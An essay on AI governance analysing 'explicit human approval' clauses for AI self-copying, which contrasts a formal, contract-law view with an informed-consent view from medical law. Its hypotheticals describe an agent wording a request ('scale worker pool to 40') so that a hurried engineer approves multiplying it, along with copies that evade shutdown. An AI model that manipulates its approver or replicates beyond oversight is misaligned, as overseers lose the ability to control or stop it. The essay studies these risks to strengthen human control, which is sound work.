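# Informed and nominal human approval of AI self-copying

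## What approval clauses for AI self-copying say and leave open

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers that its developer produced by training. The file does nothing until a program loads it onto a computer and runs it, and each running copy is an *instance* of the model. Self-copying means that an AI system starts another running instance of itself, whether an exact copy or a new system of similar or greater ability. An AI agent (a model that can act through software tools as well as write text) could do this in two ways. It could tell its developer's hosting service to start another instance, which leaves the file where it was and lets the developer still shut off every copy from one place. Or it could send the file to another machine and run it there, after which no one can shut off every copy from one place.

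The main worry is that operators may fail to shut down every copy, since a single surviving copy that can start others is enough to undo a shutdown. *AI red lines* (2025), written by members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI, warns that self-replication undermines human control and can amplify harm, particularly where systems evade shutdown mechanisms. If operators had a 99% chance of finding and stopping any given copy, and the chances were independent (a simplification), they would have about a 67% chance of stopping all of 40 copies and about one chance in ten million of stopping all of 1,600.

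People disagree about how near this danger is. Researchers have already got models to copy themselves in laboratory tests, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* (2026). *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from US Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill to fund ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out in 2025 that typing a few commands, or at worst cutting power to some servers, will usually stop any system now running.

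Copying is also useful, so most of the proposed bans allow a system to copy itself if a human has approved it. This exception is the approval clause, and the person who must approve the copying is the approver.

### Four wordings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists things no AI system should do or be able to do. Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The World Economic Forum council members published their list in March 2025. In September 2025, the French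 Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Signed by more than 200 prominent people, it urges governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026.

| Text | Words on approval | What the words apply to |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | "explicit human approval and assistance" | What an AI system should be able to do |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "explicit human approval or permission" | A capability or propensity that could pose severe risks |
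| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | None; systems must not copy themselves "autonomously" | What an AI system does |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | "explicit human authorization" | The development and deployment of systems capable of unauthorized replication |

None of these is binding law, and they differ a good deal in force. The Seoul ministers recognised a risk but did not ban anything. The council members said that listing a red line did not mean they wanted it in regulation. The Global Call itself does not mention copying; the wording on authorization comes from examples in its FAQ, which the organisers say may not capture every signatory's views.

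The Beijing scientists wrote "approval *and assistance*", apparently because they wanted a person to take some part in the copying as well as agree to it, for instance by supplying the machines or the passwords. That would be a real safeguard, since a system that needs a person's help with every copy cannot multiply faster than people help it. But they did not say what counts as assistance, and clicking a button might be enough. The Seoul ministers' looser wording, "approval *or permission*", leaves room for a standing permission, given once in advance for a whole class of actions. The ministers also named "manipulation and deception" in the same sentence as another way a system might evade human oversight, but they did not say whether an approval that a system got by manipulation counts as approval.

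The IDAIS wording is that no system "should be able to" copy itself without approval, and the Global Call's example likewise concerns systems *capable* of doing so. These clauses forbid an ability rather than an act, so an agent that always asks first still breaks the rule if it could have copied itself without asking. To comply, the developer has to build a control that blocks copying until a human approves it. Software can check that the approval came from the right account, but it can't as easily check what the person understood. A rule about ability therefore probably favours a minimal definition of approval that software can verify from a log.

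"Autonomously" is the vaguest of these words. If an engineer tells an agent to finish a job by any means and the agent starts ten copies, one reader will call that autonomous and another will say the engineer ordered it. The council members used "unauthorized self-replication" in their introduction and "autonomously" in the list, as if they meant the same thing. FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project hosted the Beijing meeting, did something similar in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), whose summary refers to systems that can "autonomously replicate" and omits the approval clause.

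*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines a red line on AI behaviour as a limit that a system should never cross "even if explicitly instructed to do so". It also describes autonomous self-replication as a system copying or improving itself "without human approval". But an explicit instruction to make a copy looks very much like explicit approval. If it is approval, a human can lift the limit by giving the instruction, so the limit isn't a red line in the post's sense. If it isn't, approval requires something more than an instruction, and that requirement should be spelled out.

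### A yes in two seconds

In one hypothetical case, an AI agent that runs data jobs for a company sends an engineer a *permission prompt*, a request to allow one action before the agent carries it out. The prompt reads "scale worker pool to 40". In most systems a worker is a simple process that takes items off a queue, and engineers routinely approve such changes. In this system each worker is a copy of the agent, with the same tools and access, so each can start more copies. If all 40 did what the first agent did, the next round would have 1,600 copies and the one after that 64,000. The engineer clicks yes in two seconds, and the log records her name, the time, the request and the word "approved".

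The engineer's click was *explicit* human approval in the ordinary sense of the word, because it was a plain yes to the request on the screen. "Explicit" rules out silence, so the agent could not have waited ten minutes, heard nothing and gone ahead. It also rules out implication, so the agent could not have reasoned that the engineer must want more copies because she wanted the job done by Friday.

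"Explicit" describes only the form of the approval. It leaves open whether the engineer knew that a worker was a copy of the agent, knew that copies could start copies, or weighed the request. Approval can also be explicit when it is obtained by manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing her judgment rather than giving her reasons. "Scale worker pool to 40" is not false, and approval of it is still explicit even if the requesting system (the AI system that asks to be allowed to copy itself) picked that phrase because engineers approve it without scrutiny. The Beijing scientists drew a separate red line against systems that mislead their designers or regulators, but they did not tie it to approval.

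An *informed approval* is a yes that a person gives with adequate understanding of the consequences, free from manipulation, and after real deliberation. A *nominal approval* is a yes that a person gave and a system recorded without that understanding, freedom from manipulation or deliberation. Both produce the same log entry. A click within two seconds suggests that an approval was nominal but doesn't prove it, because an engineer who designed the worker pool and spent last week deciding how many copies it could safely hold might click just as quickly.

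She might also have clicked because the agent's earlier requests had all been fine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output or recommendation instead of checking for oneself. One reader of the Global Call's announcement on LessWrong raised a related doubt about AI systems that improve themselves, writing that a human in the loop who only "rubber-stamps" the systems' decisions might not slow things down by much.

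### Later texts do not fill the gap

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left definitions to future "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", and its 2026 version keeps that sentence. Politicians and companies made many new proposals in autumn 2026, but none of the leaders' statement, the sponsors' summaries or the press accounts described below defines what makes an approval valid.

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control", but do not mention copying or approval. A bill that Rep. Ro Khanna announced a week later comes closer to an approval clause. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls,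 until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Approval would therefore come from a federal agency, whereas the four earlier texts do not specify which human must approve. The bill leaves open what the agency would have to understand before approving, and it covers self-improvement, which only partly overlaps with self-copying.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) would have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", but its summary has no clause on copying. The bill does require a government licence to develop or distribute a model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A company could hold that licence and still have no rule for an engineer asked to approve an AI's self-copying.

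The only proposal that includes time to deliberate is the outline for legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that it includes a "speed limit" on self-improvement to keep humans in the loop, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. A waiting period allows deliberation but doesn't require it, and this one covers new generations of models, not further copies of an existing model. The newest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), dates from 4 December. The Institute's summary describes independent safety testing before use and an outright ban on the most dangerous systems, but doesn't mention approval of copies.

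### What counts as a copy

The OECD-site post lists self-replication among the easier red lines to define because it "involves identifiable actions and outcomes". That is reasonable for a file that turns up on a stranger's server, but less obvious inside an ordinary AI service, where starting new instances of a model is routine. The provider's software starts more instances when more customers arrive, and an agent with a large task may start sub-agents, further instances that each take a part of it. The numbers can be large. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in a single safety exercise, which ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

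The definition of a copy determines how many approvals are needed. If only a file that leaves the developer's servers counts, the engineer's forty workers are not copies and did not need her approval. If every new running instance counts, they are forty copies, and the next round needs 1,600 more approvals unless her first approval also covers the copies' own copies. None of the four texts deals with such descendants. The IDAIS wording adds new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which covers a successor model but not a large number of smaller, weaker ones. Another LessWrong commenter objected that the Global Call's example might cover evolutionary algorithms, an old programming method in which candidate solutions reproduce inside a program. The reply was that this is nothing like a program spreading across the internet. That is true, but the example's wording does not make that distinction.

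A narrow definition of copying lets an agent multiply inside its developer's own data center without human approval, while a broad one can produce more requests than reviewers can examine carefully. If a company's agents started 5,000 sub-agents a day and reviewers spent two minutes on each request, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or the full-time work of 21 people. In practice, the company would hire two or three reviewers, and they would spend less time on each request. A broad definition is therefore likely to cause *approval fatigue*, the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate.

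People who want a human to approve self-copying can take three views of the engineer's click. The most permissive is that the click is enough, because she had the authority, the request was on her screen, she said yes, and the company can hold her to it. A stricter view is based on medicine and research ethics, where a signature without understanding does not count as consent. Under this view, her approval was valid only if she understood what forty copies could lead to, nobody had manipulated her, and she had actually thought about it. The most sceptical view is that no standard for her click is adequate, because people who approve requests one at a time, all day, at the prompting of a capable machine, cannot do it reliably, so the limit on copying has to depend on something other than her judgment.

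## The view that a clear yes from an authorized person is enough

On the permissive, or formal, view, the engineer's click was a valid approval regardless of what she understood about the forty copies. None of the proposals to restrict self-copying contains an argument for this view, so the case for it has to rest on general points about enforcement and on contract law, where judges have since at least the 1870s held people to documents they never read.

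### A test that outsiders can apply

Suppose an inspector visits the engineer's company under some future treaty and asks for the approval log and a count of the agent's running instances. The log has one approval, for 40 copies, but 46 instances are running, five more than the original agent and its approved copies. The inspector can show anyone that the company has broken the rule. Nuclear safeguards also rely on amounts that an outsider can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

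If the rule instead required the engineer to have understood what she approved, the inspector would have to interview her, perhaps months later, and she would have a strong incentive to say she had understood. An inspector from a rival country might not be allowed to interview her.

Courts regularly judge states of mind. Whether a killing is murder or manslaughter, for example, often depends on what the killer intended. But a criminal court can compel witnesses, hear them for weeks and reach its verdict after the event. An approval clause has to work before the copy starts and, if it is in a treaty, between governments that don't trust each other. This is probably the formalist's best point, although it is weaker for a national statute, whose enforcers can call witnesses.

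Even a careless approval does some good. Supporters of these bans worry most about a system that copies itself to another machine without asking anyone, and a rule that requires only a yes forbids that. The rule also gives operators a list of copies to look for if they ever have to shut the system down, even if the engineer approved them without thinking. It protects less well against a system that is willing to ask. If approvers say yes to nearly everything, a system trying to multiply loses very little by requesting permission.

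### Why a signature binds someone who has not read

In *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited*, an English case from 1934, a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading it. She sued when the machine did not work properly. Small print on the form excluded every express or implied promise about the machine, and the court found for the seller. Lord Justice Scrutton said that without fraud or misrepresentation a signature binds the signer, and that "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

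The Privy Council explained in *Martin Cashin and others Vs. Peter J. Cashin* (1938), an appeal from Newfoundland, that a deed binds a person who had ample opportunity to read it, whether or not he read or understood it, "because he has chosen to execute it".

Both decisions rest on the objective theory of assent. A person agrees to something if her words and conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to believe that she agrees, whatever she privately thinks. The High Court of Australia restated the theory in 2004, in a passage that Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004) reproduces.

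Signing the form in that case, *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004), was quite similar to answering a permission prompt. A manager at a medical wholesaler signed a haulage company's form just below a printed request to read the conditions on the back. He did not read them. One of the fifteen conditions freed the haulier from responsibility for damage to the goods. The haulier later let a large quantity of flu vaccine get to the wrong temperature. The High Court of Australia overturned a judgment of $683,061.86 against the haulier.

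According to Oxford University Press' *Contract Law*, the court reasoned that a signature represents to the other side either that the signer has read and approves the document or that she is willing to take the chance of being bound by it. This helps the formalist's case a good deal. The engineer's two-second click would mean either "I have checked this" or "I haven't checked, and I'll answer for it", and the company can hold her to it either way. If she knows this in advance, she has a reason to take care.

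### Approvals that the developer later disowns

If not reading a contract were an excuse, people who had signed bad ones would claim not to have read them. A developer might make a similar claim if one of the forty copies damaged a customer's systems. If a valid approval required understanding, the developer could say that its engineer had not understood the request, that the agent had in effect copied itself, and that the developer was not responsible for what the copy did. The engineer would probably support this story, since it would make her look less responsible for the copy's release.

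The seriousness of this problem depends on the rest of the law. Under a ban on unapproved copying, a company that disowned its approval would be admitting that the copy was unapproved, which could leave it worse off. Disowning the approval helps only where the law holds nobody responsible for copies that start without a valid one. Legislators could also let a regulator or an injured customer challenge an approval as uninformed while barring the developer from doing so.

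The formalist can reply that this one-way rule also creates a problem. Almost any approval that ended badly will look careless in hindsight, so a developer that followed every step could never be sure that its approvals would stand. That worry is fair, but it seems to me less serious than wholesale disowning, and a statute could reduce it by specifying in advance what the developer has to do.

### What the click has to say

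Contract law does put one limit on treating a click as agreement, and it matters for the engineer. In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a free program called SmartDownload, which users alleged sent Netscape private information about what they downloaded. Netscape wanted the dispute to go to private arbitration, as its license required, but the only mention of that license was below the "Download" button, where users had to scroll down to see it.

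The court accepted that failing to read a contract is no excuse. It still refused to enforce the license, because clicking a download button does not signal agreement to terms unless it is clear that the click will have that effect. Most of these users had also installed Netscape's browser, whose installer would not finish until they clicked "Yes" to a license shown on the screen. The court described that click as express agreement.

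One of the users, whom the court called relatively sophisticated, testified that he hadn't thought he was downloading a program, "merely a piece of download technology". The engineer may have made the same kind of mistake, since nothing in "Scale worker pool to 40" indicates that each worker is a copy of the agent. The court asked what a reasonably prudent person in the user's position would have known. By that test, her approval might stand if everyone on her team knew what a worker was. Otherwise it looks doubtful even under contract law.

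A formalist who relies on contract law should therefore require both a yes and a request that names the act, for instance "start 40 copies of this agent, each able to start more". This is still a formal test, since the inspector can check the wording in the log without asking how the engineer understood it.

### How few people read what they accept

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how often people look at software licenses before buying. It used records from US households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they visited. The records covered visits from 45,091 households to the sites of 66 software companies in January 2007.

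In 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, users opened the license 55 times, or about once in 2,200 visits. Among people who reached the checkout, the highest rate on any of the study's measures was 0.17%. Those who opened a license rarely read it through. They spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, while a typical license would take 8 to 10 minutes to read. In the version that Bakos and colleagues published in 2014, which covered 90 companies, the rate was again one or two shoppers per thousand.

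The 2009 study left out companies that made customers click "I agree" at checkout, so it measured how many people go looking for terms, whereas a permission prompt shows the approver the request. *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, a blog post by the usability firm MeasuringU, reports that about 2,500 people whose installer showed them the license spent a median of 6 seconds on that screen. It deserves less weight because it is a blog post about volunteers from one company's feedback program, but it suggests that putting the text on the screen doesn't help much.

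Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided as when they were fair. Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), describe a company that hid a reward offer in its license. Four months passed before a user noticed it and claimed $1,000.

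People also seem to overstate how much they read. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of students said they skim or read parts of a standard contract before entering a transaction. The students and the shoppers are different groups facing different contracts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. It gives the formalist some support, because approvers' own accounts of what they read are poor evidence to base a rule on. It also means that an outsider can learn almost nothing from a recorded yes to standard text about what the person knew.

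### Why the law enforces unread terms anyway

Judges know that people don't read the terms they agree to. They enforce them partly because commerce would be very difficult if every unread agreement were void, and partly because other things limit the harm. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that a customer who signs a form gives "blanket assent" to its reasonable terms. Courts can refuse to enforce a term so one-sided that it would shock an informed buyer. Sellers also have reputations to protect, and in some cases the buyer can return the product.

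Economists have offered another reason, the *informed minority*. If enough buyers read the terms and walk away from bad ones, sellers will offer everyone good terms, including the people who never read them. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many readers this would take. Suppose better terms cost the seller 20% of the price of each sale, and producing another copy of the software costs nothing. Offering better terms is then more profitable only if more than 20% of buyers would read the bad terms and leave. About 0.1% of buyers opened the license, some 200 times too few, so the informed minority can't be protecting buyers, at least in this market.

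The remaining protections apply only partly to self-copying. A developer still has a reputation to lose, but a court cannot remove the dangerous part of a copy that is already running on someone else's machine, and nobody can return the copy for a refund. Careless signatures are tolerable in contract law because it mostly decides who pays afterwards, whereas an approval clause is supposed to prevent some copies from starting.

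Formalists could borrow one of these protections. If a signature covers only the reasonable terms of a form, an approval could cover only the copying that a reasonable approver would expect from the request. The engineer's yes would then cover forty workers but not the 1,600 copies that those workers might start. This would settle whether an approval extends to a copy's descendants, which the existing proposals leave open, without anyone having to find out what the engineer was thinking.

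### Whether the signer could have taken care

Making someone answerable encourages care only if she can take it. The manager in the Australian case could have turned the form over, asked for advice or compared the conditions with those of other hauliers. The Privy Council likewise assumed "ample opportunity of reading". An engineer with a vague prompt and a hundred more in the queue has much less opportunity to check what she is approving. There may also be no document that would tell her what forty copies will do, so recording her name in the log mostly serves to identify whom to blame.

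The license study gives a little evidence on incentives. Users opened the license in about one in 700 visits for free programs, which Bakos and colleagues considered somewhat more suspicious, compared with one in 2,200 for paid software. People are apparently more likely to look when they see more reason to, but they still rarely do. A shopper who skips a license seldom suffers for it, while an engineer could lose her job over a bad copy, so the figures for shoppers may understate how carefully she would read.

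A formalist would add that the engineer can always say no. If she can't tell what a request means, refusing it usually just causes a delay. If her employer sends her too many requests, or punishes her for refusing them, the law can make the employer liable for what the copies do, which gives the employer a reason to send fewer, clearer requests. This is a good answer for ordinary damage but a weaker one for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns, and the threat of liability adds little deterrence beyond that point.

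### People who never agreed

The café owner risked her own money, but the engineer's click exposes her company's customers, and possibly a great many strangers, to a risk they did not accept. Contract law sometimes holds people to a document that someone else signed. Alphapharm, the company that lost $683,061.86 in the Australian case, had not signed the haulier's form. But it had left the wholesaler to make the arrangements with the haulier, and it had its own insurance, whereas the public has not left the engineer to act on its behalf.

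Harm to others can be a reason to hold signers to their word more firmly. vLex's *Gallie v Lee* concerns a 78-year-old widow who had broken her spectacles and signed what her nephew's business associate told her was a gift of her house to the nephew. It was a different document, but she remained bound by it to a building society that had relied on it to lend money. Upholding her signature protected the lender. The people a runaway copy might harm are better protected by a rule that invalidates a careless approval before the copy starts, so in the engineer's case concern for third parties counts against the signature rule.

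The formalist's best reply is to compare the engineer to an official who signs a building permit. The permit is valid, although the neighbours never agreed to the building, because the law gave the official the power to sign it. The city can also discipline a careless official without cancelling every permit she issued. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the engineer works for the company that wants the copies, while the official does not work for the builder. A formalist could accept this and require the approver to be a public official, which would change who must approve but not the formal test.

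## The view that approval must meet the conditions of informed consent

On the stricter view, an approver must know what she is approving, whether she is an engineer or a public official. If the engineer took "worker" in its usual sense and didn't realise that each of the forty was a copy of the agent, her click would not count as approval of self-copying, even if the log clearly recorded it as such. This standard comes from medicine and medical research, where judges spent much of the twentieth century working out what a patient must know for her consent to be valid.

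### From permission to informed consent

Mary Schloendorff entered a New York hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and told her they could identify it only by examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination and told several people there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

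In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the New York Court of Appeals accepted as true, for the appeal, Mary Schloendorff's claim that she had not consented to her operation. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants.

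Cardozo had a limited form of consent in mind. According to a legal history on the LSU Law Center website, a doctor in that period had to tell the patient what he was going to do, but not the risks. Even so, Schloendorff's consent to an examination did not cover an operation, although a nurse had told her that the preparation for both was the same. By the same reasoning, an engineer who agrees to more workers has not agreed to more agents. A formalist who wants the request to name the act would accept this much. The stricter view also requires the approver to know the act's possible consequences.

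That requirement appears in *The Nuremberg Code*, ten principles for experiments on people that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force, fraud, deceit, duress and "over-reaching", and must have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision. Before accepting consent, the experimenter must explain the experiment's purpose, its method and any hazards that can reasonably be expected. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment also has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, which they cannot safely delegate.

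American courts reached a similar rule for ordinary treatment ten years later. Martin Salgo, who had a partly blocked aorta, lost the use of his legs after doctors injected dye into it for an X-ray. The doctors admitted they had not explained the dangers. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the California Court of Appeal said a doctor is liable if he withholds facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get that consent. The court also allowed doctors some discretion over what to tell a frightened patient, as long as they fully disclosed the facts "necessary to an informed consent". It did not say how a doctor could do both. It ordered a new trial because of errors in the jury instructions.

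### Who decides what the patient needs to know

*Salgo* did not settle how much doctors must disclose. The *professional standard* requires them to tell patients what doctors customarily tell them, while the *reasonable-patient standard* requires them to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know before deciding.

Most American courts still used the professional standard when Jerry Canterbury's case came up. Canterbury was 19 when he had an operation for back pain in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. He did not tell Canterbury, and he told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice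 because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

The D.C. Circuit, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), rejected the professional standard. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and worried that courts would mistake a habit of silence for one. They also thought that a standard set by doctors would take the decision away from the patient. Spence's silence was therefore a matter for a jury. (Canterbury lost at the retrial, according to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, from the nurses' association AORN.)

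The court replaced custom with the standard of *material risk*, meaning a risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Whether a risk is material depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a very small chance of death can be material. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. The judges refused to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk. They also set no numerical threshold, and the earlier cases they cited do not suggest one. One court had required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss, while another had excused a doctor who did not mention a 1.5% chance of losing an eye.

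British courts took longer to change. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her obstetrician knew that women with diabetes had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during delivery. The obstetrician did not mention the risk, because she believed that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. Complications occurred during the delivery, and Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy.

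The Scottish courts found for the health board. They applied the professional standard, with some qualifications, and focused on the small chance of grave injury to the baby. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court reversed them and adopted the reasonable-patient standard. It added that a doctor must also disclose a risk if she should know that this particular patient would care about it. The court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the 9–10% risk of the emergency itself, regardless of the chance of grave injury.

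The choice of standard affects what a permission prompt must disclose. Under a professional standard, "scale worker pool to 40" would be an adequate request if most developers' agents used similar wording, so the industry would in effect decide what its own approvers need to know. That seems a poor basis for a rule meant to restrain the industry, particularly as developers have had only a few years to form any custom. Under a reasonable-patient standard, the developer would have to disclose what a sensible engineer would want to know before letting an agent copy itself. It could not omit a risk on the grounds that engineers who knew of it would refuse, which was roughly the excuse given by both Spence and Montgomery's obstetrician.

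Both courts also rejected the idea that a doctor may wait for questions. The UK Supreme Court observed that a patient who knows little may not realise there is anything to ask about. Similarly, the engineer may not know to ask whether a worker is an agent if nothing in the request suggests it.

### Disclosure without understanding

These cases do not fully support the stricter view. In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit explained that a doctor's duty is to make a reasonable effort to convey the information, even if the patient does not fully grasp it. The UK Supreme Court came closer to requiring understanding in *Montgomery*. It described the doctor's role as a dialogue meant to ensure that the patient understands, and said that a doctor does not fulfil it by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. But *Montgomery* still requires only reasonable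 care, so a careful doctor whose patient misunderstands her has not broken the law.

The law requires only reasonable effort mainly out of fairness to doctors, who cannot be sure what their patients understand and should not be held liable for a misunderstanding they took every sensible step to prevent. Some ethicists would make this fairness part of the idea of consent itself. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), an article about clinical research, challenges the usual view that consent is valid when it is the subject's autonomous authorization, and proposes a model based on fair dealing between the two parties.

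The argument from fairness is weaker when an AI system is asking for approval to copy itself. A legislature could exempt a developer from any penalty if it explained the request properly, but still prohibit the copy from starting if the engineer turns out to have misunderstood, so the developer would lose only some time.

### Two senses of informed consent

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the best-known account of how consent can be legally adequate without being real. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986), they name three conditions for autonomous action: the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and without being controlled by others. Their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* uses these conditions to distinguish two meanings of "informed consent".

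In the first sense, informed consent is an *autonomous authorization*. A patient gives it if she has substantial understanding, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. Someone who authorizes an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to do it, and she must understand that she is taking on some responsibility for what follows. A patient who merely submits to the doctor's orders has not done this. Faden and Beauchamp compare her to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

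In the second sense, informed consent is *effective consent*, meaning any consent that satisfies the rules of the institution that asks for it. The rules might require a signed form, a witness or a one-day wait. They mostly govern the behaviour of the person seeking consent, because an institution can monitor that more easily than what a patient understands.

A person can give either kind of consent without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old whose twin sister urgently needs a kidney. Carol has expected this for years, talks it over with the transplant team and with friends, and agrees to donate. Her authorization is autonomous, but it is not effective because nobody under 21 in her state can legally consent to surgery. In the opposite case, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information,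 even if the actual patient did not. Even if the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent was valid if a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing the facts.

This is the difference between informed and nominal approval. The engineer's recorded click satisfies the approval clause, much as a signed form satisfied the North Carolina statute, but she may not have understood what she was approving. An engineer is in Carol's position if she designed the worker pool and knows exactly what forty copies could do, but has lost her approval rights because her password expired.

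Faden and Beauchamp's conditions do not include deliberation, which is part of informed approval as defined here. A patient who understands a treatment and is free of pressure can authorize it immediately. Deliberation matters mostly because people seldom reach an adequate understanding without it. It can happen before the click, and Carol had done most of hers before the accident.

### What the engineer would need

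To authorize copying intentionally, the engineer has to know that she is authorizing copying. People consent to an act under a description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it, and the only description she had was "scale worker pool to 40". The developer could fix this by having its software write the request in fixed terms whenever an agent tries to start another instance. The engineer should also understand that approving the request makes her answerable for the copies. If she sees the prompt as a nuisance to clear so the job can continue, she is closer to going along with the copying than to authorizing it.

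The approver needs more than a better label to have substantial understanding of what she is approving. If the topics that the D.C. Circuit listed for doctors were adapted to this case, the request would cover the dangers of starting the copies, the alternatives, and what happens if she refuses. It might explain that each copy has the same access as the agent and can start others without asking, that ordinary scripts could do the same work more slowly, and that without any copies the job will finish on Monday instead of Friday.

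Most engineers would want to know the risk that the operators will fail to stop a copy, even if a surviving copy would probably do no harm. In the earlier example, operators who were 99% likely to stop any given copy still had about one chance in three of missing at least one of forty. The developer might object that the chance of a catastrophe from forty copies is minute and that mentioning it would only alarm people. The Scottish courts made a similar mistake in Montgomery's case when they looked only at the gravest outcome and not at the risk of an obstructed delivery, which is the counterpart of a copy that the operators fail to stop. The one-in-three figure alone would not settle whether the risk is material, because the UK Supreme Court warned against reducing materiality to percentages, and a surviving copy that cannot reach the internet is a much smaller worry than one that can.

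These conditions don't require the engineer to be given a long explanation each time. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a doctor who is about to have an operation may need no disclosure at all. Likewise, the engineer who designed the pool could give informed approval to a one-line request.

The last condition is freedom from control. Faden and Beauchamp hold that an authorization can be autonomous wherever the proposal came from, so the agent may come up with the plan itself, but hiding something from the engineer would count against the approval. Under *Salgo*, a doctor may not play down known dangers to get consent. An agent that chose the phrase "worker pool" to get an easy yes would be doing much the same, although philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The engineer's employer can also control her, for instance by marking her down for every job she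 delays.

Courts can enforce these duties against a doctor but not against an agent, because an agent cannot be sued. The duties could instead fall on the people who deploy the agent, much as *The Nuremberg Code* makes everyone who starts or directs an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent. Those people would have to make sure that the agent's requests were honest and that the approver understood them, and they could not leave the agent to judge whether she did.

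### Risks that other people bear

The comparison with medicine has a serious weakness. A patient who agrees to surgery accepts a risk to her own body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise describes one person consenting to another's doing something *to her*. The engineer is approving something that will not be done to her and that mostly puts customers and strangers at risk. She cannot give up their rights for them, however well she understands the request.

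*Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as a way of waiving obligations, prohibitions and rights that otherwise stay in force. A surgeon may not normally cut people open, and a patient can waive that prohibition for one operation on herself but not for her neighbour. If members of the public have a right not to be exposed to runaway AI systems, the engineer's approval does not waive it.

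A formalist might add that the proposals never required informed consent. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term to medicine and research, and say that people who draw up contracts and leases usually ask for something like "express written consent". The phrase "explicit human approval" sounds closer to the language of a lease than to that of a medical consent form. But this is weak evidence of what the drafters wanted, because they didn't define the phrase.

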